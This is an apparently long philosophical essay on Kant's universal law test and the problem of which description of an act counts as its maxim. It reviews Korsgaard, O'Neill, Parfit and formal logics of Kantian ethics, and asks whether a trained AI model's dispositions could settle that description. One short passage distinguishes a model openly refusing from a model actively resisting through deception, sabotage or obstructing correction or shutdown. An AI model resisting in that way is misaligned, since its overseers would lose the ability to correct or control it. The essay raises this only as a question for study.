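# Kant's universal law test and the trained dispositions of AI models: what is the maxim, and can disobedience pass?

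## The universal law test and why the description of a maxim matters

The universal law test is the best-known part of the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). To find out whether an act is permissible, a person works out the principle behind it and asks whether that principle could hold for everyone. If it could not, the act is wrong, however useful it would be in this case. A well-known weakness of the test is that any act fits many principles, depending on how one describes it, and the verdict can change with the description.

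This difficulty also arises for AI language models. Training gives a model fairly settled tendencies to comply with some requests and refuse others, and researchers can probe those tendencies repeatedly, which nobody can do with a person's intention. Training may therefore settle the description of a model's acts better than intention settles the description of human ones. If so, Kant's test might give a definite verdict on a model that disobeys the people it works for.

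### The maxim and the false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines a maxim as the "subjective principle" of a person's willing, which is the rule the person actually acts on, shaped by his own desires and ignorance. A law, by contrast, holds for every rational being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the standard form of a maxim as doing A in circumstances C in order to achieve G. The maxim therefore includes the goal. "Borrow money" only describes behaviour, while "when short of money, borrow some in order to pay the rent" is a policy a person could adopt.

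Kant's Formula of Universal Law allows a person to act only on a maxim that he can "at the same time will" as a universal law. Kant soon restates this with a law of nature instead of a law in general. The restatement is easier to use because one can picture a world with that law and see what happens.

His most famous example is a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and he also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date. Kant first puts prudence to one side. Whether the lie would catch up with the man and ruin his credit is a real question, but it is a question about his interests, and the answer might well be that lying pays. To find out whether the lie is wrong, the man has to go through four steps, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction:

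1. He states his maxim. When I believe I am short of money (C), I will borrow and promise to repay, although I know I never will (A), in order to get the money (G).
2. He turns the maxim into a law of nature. Everyone who believes himself short of money now makes such a promise, as reliably as dropped stones fall.
3. He asks whether his maxim is even conceivable in that world. Lenders there know what a needy borrower's promise is worth, and they laugh at it. No promise of this kind gets anyone any money, his own included.
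4. Had the maxim survived, he would ask whether he could rationally will to act on it in such a world. The false promise never gets this far.

Kant's point is that the man can will his lie to a lender, but cannot will it together with a law that everyone in his position lies, because that law would take away the trust his lie depends on. One man's lie will not bring down the institution of lending, and Kant does not claim that it will.

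A maxim that fails the third step involves what commentators call a contradiction in conception. One that passes the third step but fails the fourth involves a contradiction in the will. Kant's example of the latter is a comfortable man who decides never to help anyone. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, and Kant remarks that the human race could get along in it. But the man will sometimes need help himself, and by willing such a law he would deprive himself of it.

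The two failures lead to duties of different strength. A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination, so one must never make such promises. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, which leaves some room for choice, as with the duty to help people sometimes and to some extent. The fourth step also needs an extra premise about what every rational agent wants, and Kant's premises here can be shaky. For example, he argues that nobody can will a world of neglected talents because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as unconvincing because people have so little time and energy, and rebuilds the argument on the weaker claim that a person's happiness depends on some people developing some talents.

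### Three readings of the contradiction

Commentators disagree about exactly what goes wrong at the third step. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorts their answers into three readings. She thinks Kant's wording supports all three, possibly because he never noticed the differences.

On the logical reading, the universal version of the maxim describes something impossible. If everyone in need promised falsely, the practice of promising to repay would die out, so the man is trying to imagine a world where people make these promises and where no such promises can be made. This reading works well for promises, which exist only as long as people generally follow the rules of promising, but it works badly for violence. Korsgaard, adapting a case from Paul Dietrichson, imagines a mother whose maxim is to kill babies who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough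 sleep. A world where every mother does this is horrible but conceivable, since killing remains possible however many people do it. Dietrichson's solution was that the maxim fails at the fourth step instead. Korsgaard replies that the fourth step produces the looser kind of duty, and the duty not to kill a child is not loose.

On the teleological reading, the natural purpose of self-love is to preserve life, so a law of nature under which self-love leads people to suicide would turn the instinct against its own purpose. Korsgaard objects that the person contemplating suicide has no stake in that purpose. He can say, without contradicting his maxim, that the world may as well do without the instinct.

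Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the contradiction is that if everyone in C did A to achieve G, A would no longer achieve G. A maxim fails when its means work only because most people do not use them. For example, a false promise to repay a loan works because other borrowers are honest.

Her main argument for it comes from Kant's account of means and ends. To will something, rather than merely wish for it, is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause works through means. So anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means, insofar as he is rational. The false promiser relies on the rule that a false promise is a way to get cash, while willing a world in which that rule is false. He is working against his own purpose, which is a practical contradiction.

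The practical reading also handles two old objections well. G. W. F. Hegel objected that a world without deposits or promises contains no contradiction. Korsgaard agrees, but the false promiser needs promises to exist because he is about to use one. F. H. Bradley objected that "help the poor" would fail the test, since universal help would leave no poor people to help. The maxim passes on the practical reading because its goal is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty does not thwart that goal.

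Korsgaard acknowledges gaps in her reading of the test. It can rule out some violent acts, such as murdering a rival to get his job, because if that were the normal way to get a job, the murderer would be the next victim, and one has to be alive to hold a job. Killing for revenge is harder to rule out, because the avenger gets what he wanted even if everyone does the same. Her reading also fails to rule out the suicide case. She adds that Kant's theory is least plausible where other people have already brought evil into the situation, as when he forbids lying to a murderer or denies any right of revolution. This weakness matters for disobedience, which often begins with someone else's bad order.

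Pauline Kleingeld has more recently argued for a "volitional" reading, on which the contradiction arises within the will of someone who tries to will both the maxim and its universal version. Walschots (2023), in *The Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, suggests that this reading may need to be closer to Korsgaard's than Kleingeld thinks. Whoever is right about Kant, the practical reading has the advantage of turning the test into a question one can work out. With C, A and G held fixed, would A still bring about G if everyone in C did A? One can ask this about a computer program as well as a person, without first settling what nature intended.

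### Anscombe's objection

The universal law test can't be applied unless we can say what the maxim is. Anscombe (1958) argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that Kant condemned lying so fiercely that he never considered whether a fuller description of a lie might matter, for instance "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". His rule about maxims is therefore "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. She made the same objection to John Stuart Mill, who she thought overlooked that murder and theft can also be described in other ways.

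O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, explains the difficulty with an example from Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and disposing of a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true, but they differ enormously in moral weight. O'Neill doubts that only Kant and Mill face this problem, as Anscombe seems to have thought, because almost any ethics has to judge acts under some description. That is a fair point, but it does not solve the problem.

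The false promise shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose that on 12 March a man borrows money from a woman named Edith Marlow and promises to repay her, knowing that he will not. Here are three maxims that fit what he does.

| Description | Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | When a lie will get me something I want, I will lie in order to get it. | Nobody takes anybody's word, so the lies get nothing. | Fails |
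| Ordinary | When I need money, I will promise falsely to repay it in order to get it. | Lenders turn needy borrowers away. | Fails |
| Tailored | When I need money on 12 March, I will promise Edith Marlow falsely to repay her in order to get it. | Hardly anyone is ever in a position to do it, and lending carries on as before. | Appears to pass |

The broad and ordinary maxims both fail the test, but rejecting the broad one also rules out a lie that hides a friend from a killer, if hiding the friend is what the liar wants. An even vaguer maxim, "When I need money, I will ask someone who has it, in order to get it," is also true of the man, and it passes easily because it leaves out the lie.

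If the tailored maxim were a law of nature, people would presumably know the law, and Edith Marlow would refuse to lend money on 12 March. The man can get around this by adding a condition that only he can check, such as having dreamt of a heron the night before. She cannot tell which borrowers have dreamt of herons, and very few have, so she has no good reason to refuse them all. She lends him the money, and the maxim passes. Nearly any act would pass with enough detail of this sort, which would make the test worthless.

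The test therefore needs a way to select the right description. Of the solutions philosophers have offered, the obvious one is to use the description under which the agent meant to act. The heron was surely no part of why the man lied. But intentions are hard to establish. Other people have to rely on the man's own account, and he has already lied. Kant thought that a person's view of his own motives was unreliable, and that even the most strenuous self-examination "can never fully get behind the covert incentives". A person can also settle on a flattering maxim after the event and sincerely believe that he acted on it all along.

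### What a trained model has in place of an intention

A language model might seem better placed here. It is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, together determine how likely each possible next word is. Training sets the weights. Developers start with random numbers and a vast store of text. Their software has the model predict each next word, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a great many times. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, or with scores for its own answers, until it generally follows instructions and refuses some of them. In ordinary use, the weights then stay the same.

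A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, called instances. Instances share the same weights and differ only in the text they have received and in the role of chance in choosing each word. A model's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it is meant to give weight to, typically the company that trained it, a business that builds a product on it, and the person typing.

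A trained disposition is a model's stable tendency, produced by training, to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. If a model refuses nearly every request to help forge an invoice, across many wordings and users, it has a disposition to refuse such requests. A single refusal would be poor evidence of one, since it might have happened by chance. Developers may write a rule against forgery and train the model towards it, but the disposition is the resulting pattern of response, not a sentence stored in the weights, and it may not match the rule.

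Two features of such dispositions bear on Anscombe's problem. The disposition exists before the act, so nobody can tailor it afterwards to suit the case. Every instance also runs on the same weights, so an instance that does A in C has many counterparts that would tend to do the same, which makes "what if everyone did that?" partly a question of fact. These points go beyond what Kant himself argued, and a strict Kantian might reject them at the outset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that current AI systems are nowhere near being moral agents in Kant's sense, and that they have no duties and cannot act morally or immorally. Even if that is right, one can state a model's disposition as a maxim and check whether it would defeat its own goal if everyone shared it. This evaluates the pattern of conduct, and perhaps the developers who trained it in, without assuming that the model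 has a will.

Disobedience is the pattern that matters most to developers, and it takes two forms. In open refusal, a model declines an instruction and says so, without hindering anyone's power to correct it or shut it down. In active resistance, it disobeys by deception or sabotage, or by obstructing correction or shutdown. Does a trained disposition fix the description of what a model does, or can the disposition itself be described in as many ways as the loan from Edith Marlow? If it does fix the description, does any disposition to disobey pass the test?

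## Philosophers' answers: what fixes a person's maxim

Kantians have been trying for about fifty years to say which description of an act belongs in a person's maxim. Onora O'Neill set out the difficulty in *The problem of relevant act descriptions*, a chapter of her 1975 book *Acting on Principle* that the second edition (2013) reprints unchanged. She observes that principles and acts stand in a many–many relation. A person can act on one principle many times and in different ways, and any single act falls under every principle that contains true descriptions of the act and the agent. A test of principles could therefore guide action by itself only if all the principles covering an act passed, or all of them failed. But the loan from Edith Marlow fell under both an ordinary maxim that fails and a tailored one, with its dream of a heron, that passes.

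O'Neill did not think that abandoning Kant would help. In her *Introduction to the second edition*, she recalls that she turned to him after losing faith in mathematical models of rational choice. Those models start from a complete list of an agent's options, and listing options requires describing them, so Anscombe's worry about descriptions seemed to her to apply there too.

### The agent's own intention

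O'Neill argued in 1975 that Kant's test already selects the relevant description of an act, because it applies only to the maxim on which the agent acts or proposes to act, not to every principle that fits the act. She wrote that the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, "incorporates a solution to the problem of relevant descriptions". The universal law formula is one version of that principle. Timmons quotes the passage in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (1997) and treats it as a challenge to any Kantian who wants more from the test.

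Her solution deals with the usual kind of tailoring. The man lied to Edith Marlow on 12 March after dreaming of a heron, but neither the date nor the dream was his reason for lying. If she had been out, he would have tried her neighbour, and if he had dreamt of a goose, he would still have borrowed the money. These details are true of his act but play no part in his policy, so he may not add them when he tests it, and the ordinary maxim he acted on fails.

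The solution depends on how well the man understands what he is doing. Suppose he has convinced himself that he will repay. His maxim is then the same as an honest borrower's, and it passes, although anyone who saw his bank statements would know that he will never repay Edith Marlow. O'Neill accepts this consequence. She separates contexts of action, in which someone is deciding what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which someone judges the act from an idealised standpoint. She concludes that Kant's theory is about "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". In Timmons's terms, the test can establish at most that an act is subjectively right, meaning that the agent reasonably believes it to be right.

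O'Neill's defence is that a person deciding what to do can't do better than act on a maxim he has vetted carefully, and she urges people to guard against self-deception, ignorance and bias. But Timmons points out that not all ignorance matters. A person signing a loan agreement needs to know whether he can repay, but not what his neurons are doing. So to vet a maxim, he has to know which facts are morally relevant, and O'Neill had given up on finding a general account of that.

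The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different problem, the rarity objection, in *On What Matters* (2011). In a passage that *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes from the book, a thief steals the wallet of a woman in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. Parfit asks us to suppose, unrealistically, that the thief's maxim is to steal in precisely this way whenever he can. The thief can happily will that everyone act on this maxim, since hardly anyone will ever get the chance. O'Neill's solution works against a thief who adds these details to his maxim afterwards, but not against one who had them in mind from the start.

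There are probably no such thieves, but that is a fact about human psychology, and the test does not guarantee it. O'Neill later took maxims to be more general than this. In *Consistency in Action* (1985), she treated them as fundamental intentions that guide a person in adopting more specific ones for particular occasions. The detail about strawberries would then be part of how someone carries out a maxim, not part of the maxim itself. Timmons objects that intentions come in many degrees of generality and that O'Neill does not explain how to find the right one. Hoesch and Sticker add in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (2021) that someone would then have to evaluate the more specific principles too, so the same problem would arise for them.

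### Acts that do not exist yet

In her later work, O'Neill starts instead from the position of someone deciding what to do. That person has no act to look at yet, unlike an observer, who can describe an act in endless ways.

Her argument draws on two kinds of judgement that Kant describes in the *Critique of Judgment*. In determining judgement, a person already has a concept or rule and asks whether a case falls under it. O'Neill's examples are seeing a bird and checking whether it is a chaffinch, and writing a cheque and working out whether it will overdraw the account. In reflecting judgement, a person has only the case and looks for a concept that fits, as when he sees a bird and wonders what sort it is. Searching for the relevant description of an act resembles reflecting judgement. But both kinds of judgement start from something that already exists, and an act that someone is still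 considering does not exist yet. *Reflections of Reason*, an article on Kant's account of practical judgement, reports O'Neill's view that such judgement is neither determining nor reflecting.

A person deciding what to do has one or more principles and has to find a way of living up to them. In *Normativity and Practical Judgement*, O'Neill argues that norms are practical because they aim to guide action, not to describe the world. They are also indeterminate, so they leave open details that any particular act must settle. "Borrow honestly", for example, does not settle how much to ask for or what to disclose, and the borrower has to work that out for a particular lender on a particular day. In the essays collected as *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill (2018) draws the same contrast between knowledge, which aims to fit the world, and action, which aims to change it. She adds that nobody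 will ever find an ethical algorithm, so applying principles requires practical judgement.

This only partly removes the difficulty for a person deciding what to do, because a maxim also describes the circumstances, and those already exist. The borrower can tell himself that he is short of money, or that he has gambled away the rent for the third month running, and which description he chooses may affect what he thinks he is proposing to do. *Reflections of Reason* also disputes O'Neill's classification, arguing that practical judgement is a kind of determining judgement in which reflecting judgement plays a significant role. If so, deciding does involve searching for a fitting concept.

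The distinction also doesn't help anyone who assesses somebody else's conduct. When Edith Marlow's brother wonders whether the borrower did wrong, for example, the act is already finished, and he can choose among all its descriptions.

### Learning what to notice

Barbara Herman, another leading Kantian, holds in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people need some moral education before they can use the test, because they must already have "some understanding of their action". She calls the knowledge they need "rules of moral salience". They help a person notice morally important features of his situation, for example that a remark would humiliate someone or that a plan depends on a lie. People generally learn these rules in childhood. Those who absorb them well become alert to what Herman calls "moral danger" and see which acts they should not undertake without a justification.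 O'Neill describes the rules as a sort of moral early warning system.

A man with a decent upbringing will notice, as he plans the loan, that he is about to deceive a woman who trusts him, and it won't occur to him that his dream about a heron is relevant. He may go ahead anyway, but he knows which maxim he has to test.

O'Neill asks how much is then left for the Categorical Imperative to decide. If the man's parents have already taught him that deceiving a lender needs a justification and that a dream does not provide one, he has most of the verdict before he applies the test. Herman answers that the rules "do not themselves generate duties". This answer has some merit, because a person who notices that a plan involves a lie could still need the test to find out whether one may lie to a killer to hide a friend.

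But O'Neill also asks what shows that the rules pick out the right features, and this is harder to answer. Suppose a trader's family taught him that a promise to a foreigner does not count. He will sincerely leave the foreigner's trust out of his maxim. Herman sees that the rules need some foundation in Kant's moral philosophy, and she looks for it in the moral law itself. O'Neill thinks Herman is torn between treating the rules as a preliminary to the test and treating them as an independent basis for moral judgement, which would make the test less important or even redundant. The philosopher John McDowell comes close to accepting that result. He describes moral judgement as a capacity to read the details of a situation correctly, with little need for principles. O'Neill objects that someone still has to show that a given reading is correct.

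### A criterion behind the procedure

O'Neill had deliberately worked with the universal law formula alone. In her chapter *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2013), she argues that the implications of a formal requirement are easier to work out than those of a richer one. If the formula yields nothing useful, she adds, we should at least be able to establish that precisely. Timmons thinks this preference has hindered Kant's readers, because the answer to the problem of relevant descriptions lies in a different formula.

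His argument begins by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle. A principle can be a criterion of rightness, which states what makes right acts right, or a decision procedure, which people use to find out what to do. The same principle need not be both. Someone might accept a utilitarian criterion, on which an act is right if it produces the most happiness, and still recommend an egoistic decision procedure, because he believes people are so bad at calculating happiness that they will produce more of it by minding their own business.

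Timmons reads Kant in the same way, taking the universal law formula as primarily a decision procedure and the Formula of Humanity as the criterion of right and wrong. That formula requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity Timmons understands the capacity to set goals and act for reasons, together with the natural capacities that support it in human beings. An act is right or wrong because of how it affects these capacities, and a feature of an act is morally relevant if it bears on them. A maxim should mention all the morally relevant features of the act and its circumstances, and no others. Kant supplies a partial list of these features in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he derives duties against lying, avarice, servility, envy, ingratitude and other vices. Timmons treats each of these words as shorthand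 for a description that is always morally relevant.

This view handles the Edith Marlow case well. Some philosophers already exclude proper names from moral judgements on purely formal grounds. That would remove her name from the tailored maxim but not the dream, because "a person who dreamt of a heron last night" is a general description even if it fits only one borrower. Timmons's view removes the dream too, because it has no bearing on anybody's capacity to choose and act. The lie stays in the maxim because it manipulates the lender. His view also handles the lie that saves a friend. That act is both a lie and the rescue of an innocent person, and both facts matter, so both go into the maxim, which Timmons thinks would pass.

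The obvious worry is that the Formula of Humanity now makes the universal law test redundant. If we know that the false promise is wrong because it manipulates the lender, we hardly need to imagine a world of false promisers as well. Timmons concedes that one can sometimes reach the verdict without the universal law test, but he defends the test as a discipline. Kant observed that people like to quibble with strict duties and bend them towards their own wishes, and someone who has to imagine everybody acting on his maxim finds it harder to make an exception for himself. The test also helps when there are moral reasons on both sides, as with the lie to the killer.

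A related objection is that the test is circular, since maxims of this kind contain moral judgements before the test begins. Timmons replies that we should have expected this. He quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who wrote that when we decide which features are relevant "we are already in the moral business", so we don't begin by sorting the facts neutrally.

The reply is fair, but it makes the test depend on a moral theory supplied beforehand. Marcus Singer had made a sharper complaint in 1961, when he suspected that people first decide an act is wrong and only then describe it as treating someone merely as a means. If he was right, people cannot use the Formula of Humanity to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones unless they already know the answer.

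Irina Schumski drew a more radical conclusion in 2017. As Hoesch and Sticker note, she denies that people need a notion of moral relevance before they can apply Kant's formulas. The formula seems to require an account of moral sensibility, the ability to see what matters in a situation, but Schumski argues that no account can meet this need without making the formula superfluous. Herman's and Timmons's difficulties suggest why, since anyone with an account rich enough to pick out the lie and ignore the heron has already done much of the moral thinking.

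Schumski traces the trouble to the common assumption that a moral principle is universal if and only if it holds for every act of the type it specifies. On that assumption, a person has to sort acts into types before he can test anything, and sorting them requires moral sensibility. Schumski rejects the assumption and proposes that the universal law formula is itself Kant's account of moral sensibility. On this view, a borrower who seriously asks whether he could will his plan as a law for everyone would come to see, through asking, that the plan exploits a lender's trust.

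That may well describe how a conscientious person thinks. It is less help to someone checking another person's reasoning, because the two can no longer agree on the maxim as a separate step before comparing verdicts. Hoesch and Sticker take the opposite view from Schumski's. They think people can't work out what they could rationally will without some prior idea of what there is reason to want.

### One policy, many acts

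Tailored maxims are too narrow, but Parfit argued that maxims can also be too broad, and that this gives Kantians a reason to stop testing policies altogether. His example in *Responses* (2017) is an egoist whose maxim is "do whatever is best for me". The egoist pays his debts to protect his reputation and saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. At other times, the same maxim would lead him to steal. He could not rationally will that everyone live by it, so the maxim fails the test. This seems to imply, absurdly, that he does wrong when he pays his debts. Parfit calls such maxims mixed, because people can act on them both rightly and wrongly.

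Parfit concludes that the wrongness of an act cannot depend on the policy behind it, and that Kantians should instead test a morally relevant description of the particular act. He compares this change to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew.

Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm replied that Kant's formula applies to maxims and not directly to acts, so it may be wrong to live by the egoist's maxim even if some of the acts he performs on it are not wrong. Parfit had anticipated something like this reply. He distinguished what a man does from "his doing of it", and argued that neither is wrong when the egoist takes medicine or puts on warmer clothes.

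Hoesch and Sticker take a different view of the medicine case. The egoist has only a cold, and when he takes the medicine alone, he harms nobody. But if someone came in and told him that a stranger would die without the remaining doses, he would take them anyway, because that is best for him. Hoesch and Sticker think that this disposition makes his way of acting defective even when he is alone. Herman had made a similar point about a reformed gangster, who feels remorse for the person he was and for things he could easily have done, as well as for what he did.

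This is a good reason to consider a person's policies, since describing only the act would not distinguish an egoist who rescues a child from a saint who does the same. But we still need a way to judge the act. Pogge and Nyholm suggest that an act is permissible if a person could perform it on at least one permissible maxim. An honest debtor in the egoist's position could pay the same debts on a maxim that passes, so the egoist's paying them is permissible. Unfortunately, this also lets the wallet thief use the strawberry maxim even if he never thought of strawberries, because it is enough that somebody could have acted on it.

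Nyholm argues that maxims are by definition very general. Hoesch and Sticker reply that very general maxims have their own problems. "Keep your promises to friends", with no exceptions, would require a man to lend a friend money for luxuries even when he owes that money to a creditor in need. Nobody could rationally will this as a law, because anyone might be the creditor. If the maxim has unstated exceptions, it gives no guidance in the cases where people need it.

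Their own solution requires a permissible maxim to refer only to morally relevant properties, though not to all of them. The thief's maxim fails because it mentions strawberries, which are irrelevant. But "keep your promises, even at a small cost to a third person, as long as nothing else is at stake" is still a policy that a person can follow on many occasions. Parfit's version, by contrast, puts every relevant property into the maxim, which reduces it to a description of one act in one situation.

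If a maxim can leave out relevant facts, a harmful act might pass the test. A man pointing a gun at someone might offer the maxim "I move my finger if I am in the mood to do so", which omits the death that would follow. Hoesch and Sticker answer that this maxim fails because it is so unspecific. If everyone could act on it, we would all live in constant danger from people whose fingers were on triggers. They leave open the case of lies that make friends happy, though a world full of such lies might destroy the trust that makes friendship valuable.

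Hoesch and Sticker's solution has the same drawback as Timmons's, because it depends on an account of moral relevance from outside the universal law formula. They count a property as relevant if it makes a difference to whether we have reason to want some state of affairs. For instance, who needs a benefit most is relevant, but the recipient's sex or skin colour is not. They also follow Parfit in asking only what a person could rationally will, and they set aside the contradiction in conception. Someone who prefers Korsgaard's practical reading can adopt their restriction on maxims but will have to work out the test's verdicts again. There is also no settled reply to Parfit. Kahn (2020), in *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, argued that the recent replies had failed and offered another, which draws on *The Metaphysics of Morals* and covers particular acts, types of act and maxims.

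### What a solution must supply

Whichever of these philosophers is right about Kant, anything that is to fix a maxim has to supply the following:

- A description that is not arbitrary. There must be a reason for including the lie and leaving out the heron, and the reason cannot be that this gives the verdict somebody wanted. Parfit's thief shows that sincerely holding a maxim is not enough.
- The right level of generality. The description has to be broad enough for many people to act on it on many occasions, and specific enough to separate paying a debt from cheating a lender.
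- A description that the agent cannot rewrite to suit itself, whether by adding a convenient condition beforehand or by settling on a flattering account afterwards. A person's intention is weakest here, because the person who reports it is usually the one with something to gain.

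## Formal models of the test and the description they must be given

A computer can apply the universal law test only to a maxim that somebody has already written in symbols. Several researchers have specified or built programs that do this, mostly to help machines reason about ethics. Psychologists have written related models to predict how ordinary people judge. For each model, we can ask where the maxim came from and whether anything in the model would exclude the dream about the heron.

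### Circumstances, act and goal

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote an early working version. It runs in Isabelle, software that searches for logical proofs and checks them, and it adds about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation. She follows Korsgaard's practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its means would stop working once everyone used them. Her definitions refer to possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be:

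- A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
- An agent s wills M if C → A(s) is true in every possible world, so that s does A wherever the circumstances hold.
- M is effective for s if, in every possible world, G comes about exactly when s wills M.
- M is not universalizable if it stops being effective for s when everybody wills it.
- M is well-formed if the circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal.

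A single axiom then prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable.

For the man who borrows from Edith Marlow, C is being short of money, A is promising falsely to repay, and G is having the money. If everybody wills this maxim, he wills it too, so it is effective only if he gets the money. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Her own proof concerns lies in general, which she defines as falsehoods whose goal requires that someone believe them, but the same reasoning applies to the loan. Nobody believes the man's promise, so he gets nothing, and the axiom prohibits his maxim. A joke is also a falsehood, but its goal does not require anyone to believe it, so the program permits joking.

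C could also include the facts that it is 12 March and that the borrower dreamt of a heron last night. The only safeguard in the definitions against such additions is the requirement that a maxim be well-formed, which has a different purpose. Singh found that without this requirement the axiom led to inconsistency, because of maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The date and the dream involve neither a false promise nor money, so the tailored maxim is as well-formed as the ordinary one.

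The formula she prints for this rule is stricter than her explanation of it. It reads ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)), in every world. An ordinary "if … then" is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the formula requires that in every possible world the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet and the agent does not act. Since nobody is short of money in every possible world, this version would reject the ordinary maxim as well as the tailored one.

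Singh concedes in a footnote that tailoring is a problem. Her example is a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. She writes that this maxim passes the test but should not. Excluding the name as morally irrelevant would require a definition of moral relevance, which she leaves to future work.

Her code may reject the John Doe maxim, but for a bad reason. It treats a circumstance as true or false of a whole world, not of a particular person. In a world where the heron circumstance holds, everyone who wills the maxim makes the false promise, whatever they dreamt, so lenders believe nobody and the maxim fails. By the same logic, if "I am short of money" holds in a world, millionaires there make false promises too. Letting circumstances vary from person to person would fix this, but the premise about trust would also need to change, because it covers only the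 case where everyone tells the lie. Someone would have to specify how many liars lenders can tolerate, and a maxim with fewer users than that would pass the test.

The program's most impressive verdict also depends on a description that a philosopher had already worked out. A murderer named Bill comes to the door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the lies, so the lie that protects Sara seems to fail the test. Korsgaard answers that Bill conceals his purpose, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar. Singh gives the program this description, and the resulting verdict is that the lie is permissible. In a comment in her code, Singh explains that her assumptions about what people would believe were too weak to produce a prohibition, so the proof does not use them.

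Singh gives another example of how much the wording matters. Critics of Kant have worried that the maxim "When I am a man, I will marry a man" fails, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men acted on it. Kantians often answer that the right maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which passes. Choosing between the two requires knowing that people generally marry for love, and the program lacks this information. It would need a separate component to turn real situations into maxims. Singh suggests that this component might use rules of thumb about moral relevance, or learn maxims by machine learning.

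She also wrote eight tests of whether a program is faithful to Kant, including whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the program can prohibit violence. Her version passes all eight, and one based on Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passes two. But none of the tests checks whether adding an irrelevant detail to a maxim changes the verdict.

### A maxim without circumstances

Leaving the circumstances out of a maxim is the obvious way to stop people from tailoring it by loading the circumstances with detail. Olson (2026) does this in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, using a system called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, where a maxim has only an act and a purpose. Olson agrees that context matters in moral reasoning, but omits it to prevent tailoring and hopes to find a safe way to bring it back.

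The logic also removes names. In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to her friend Jan to get money for travel. To turn this into a universal law, the logic replaces Karli with "every agent" and Jan, who appears only in the act, with "some agent". The resulting law is that every agent who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to some agent. The same step would remove Edith Marlow's name from the tailored maxim.

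Olson spells out the contradiction more fully than Singh's definition of effectiveness does. Under one of Olson's rules, a person who acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of that purpose. Under another, nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. When Karli wills a world of false promisers, she wills that her promise will not bring her money. If she also wills her own maxim in that world, she wills that the promise will bring her money, which contradicts the second rule.

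The logic also covers contradictions in the will. Willing anything requires being alive, and Olson adds the premise that staying alive requires help from somebody. Karli's maxim is never to help others, so that she has more leisure. If she wills that everyone adopt it, she wills a world in which she is dead and can't will anything.

The proof about false promises has a weakness, though. It assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody anywhere makes a false one. Karli's own promise already breaks that condition, so the contradiction follows from her maxim and this assumption without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional lies and plans to extend the logic with expressions such as "few" and "most".

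That would be more realistic, but it would also let rare maxims pass the test again. A borrower could move the heron from the circumstances into the purpose and promise falsely "in order to have money for the trip I dreamt about". Hardly anybody has that purpose. Removing names from the maxim doesn't help, because the dream is part of a description.

Omitting circumstances can also let the test pass acts it should reject. Olson compares Karli the murderer, who cuts Jan with a knife, with Karli the surgeon, who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. The difference in purpose is supposed to explain why only the surgery is permissible. But Jan's willingness is a circumstance, and the operation would save her life just as well if she had refused it. If all that matters is whether the means would still work, operating on her by force passes just as easily.

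Olson takes the input maxim for granted and calls this a "sincere limitation". "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and under that description it might pass the test. Following Herman and O'Neill, Olson thinks that finding the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the logic may reduce but not remove the need to build human moral intuitions into machines.

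### The agent's most general reasons

Only one of these formal proposals has a rule for choosing the description. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, test what they call action plans, which pair an act with the reasons the agent takes to justify it. In their example, a person steals a wristwatch from an open display in a shop, and his reasons are that he would like to have it and that he can get away with stealing it. The plan has no separate place for a goal, because what he wants is already among his reasons.

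Their generalization principle allows agent a to do A for reasons C only if the following is true:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ⇒ₓ means that agent x takes the reasons to justify the act, P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe something. In words, a must be able to believe that everyone could have this plan while a's own reasons still apply and a still acts. The thief cannot believe this, because if everyone stole whenever they wanted something and could get away with it, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it. Whether shops would do so is a factual question, which Kim and colleagues would answer by asking shop owners or by machine learning.

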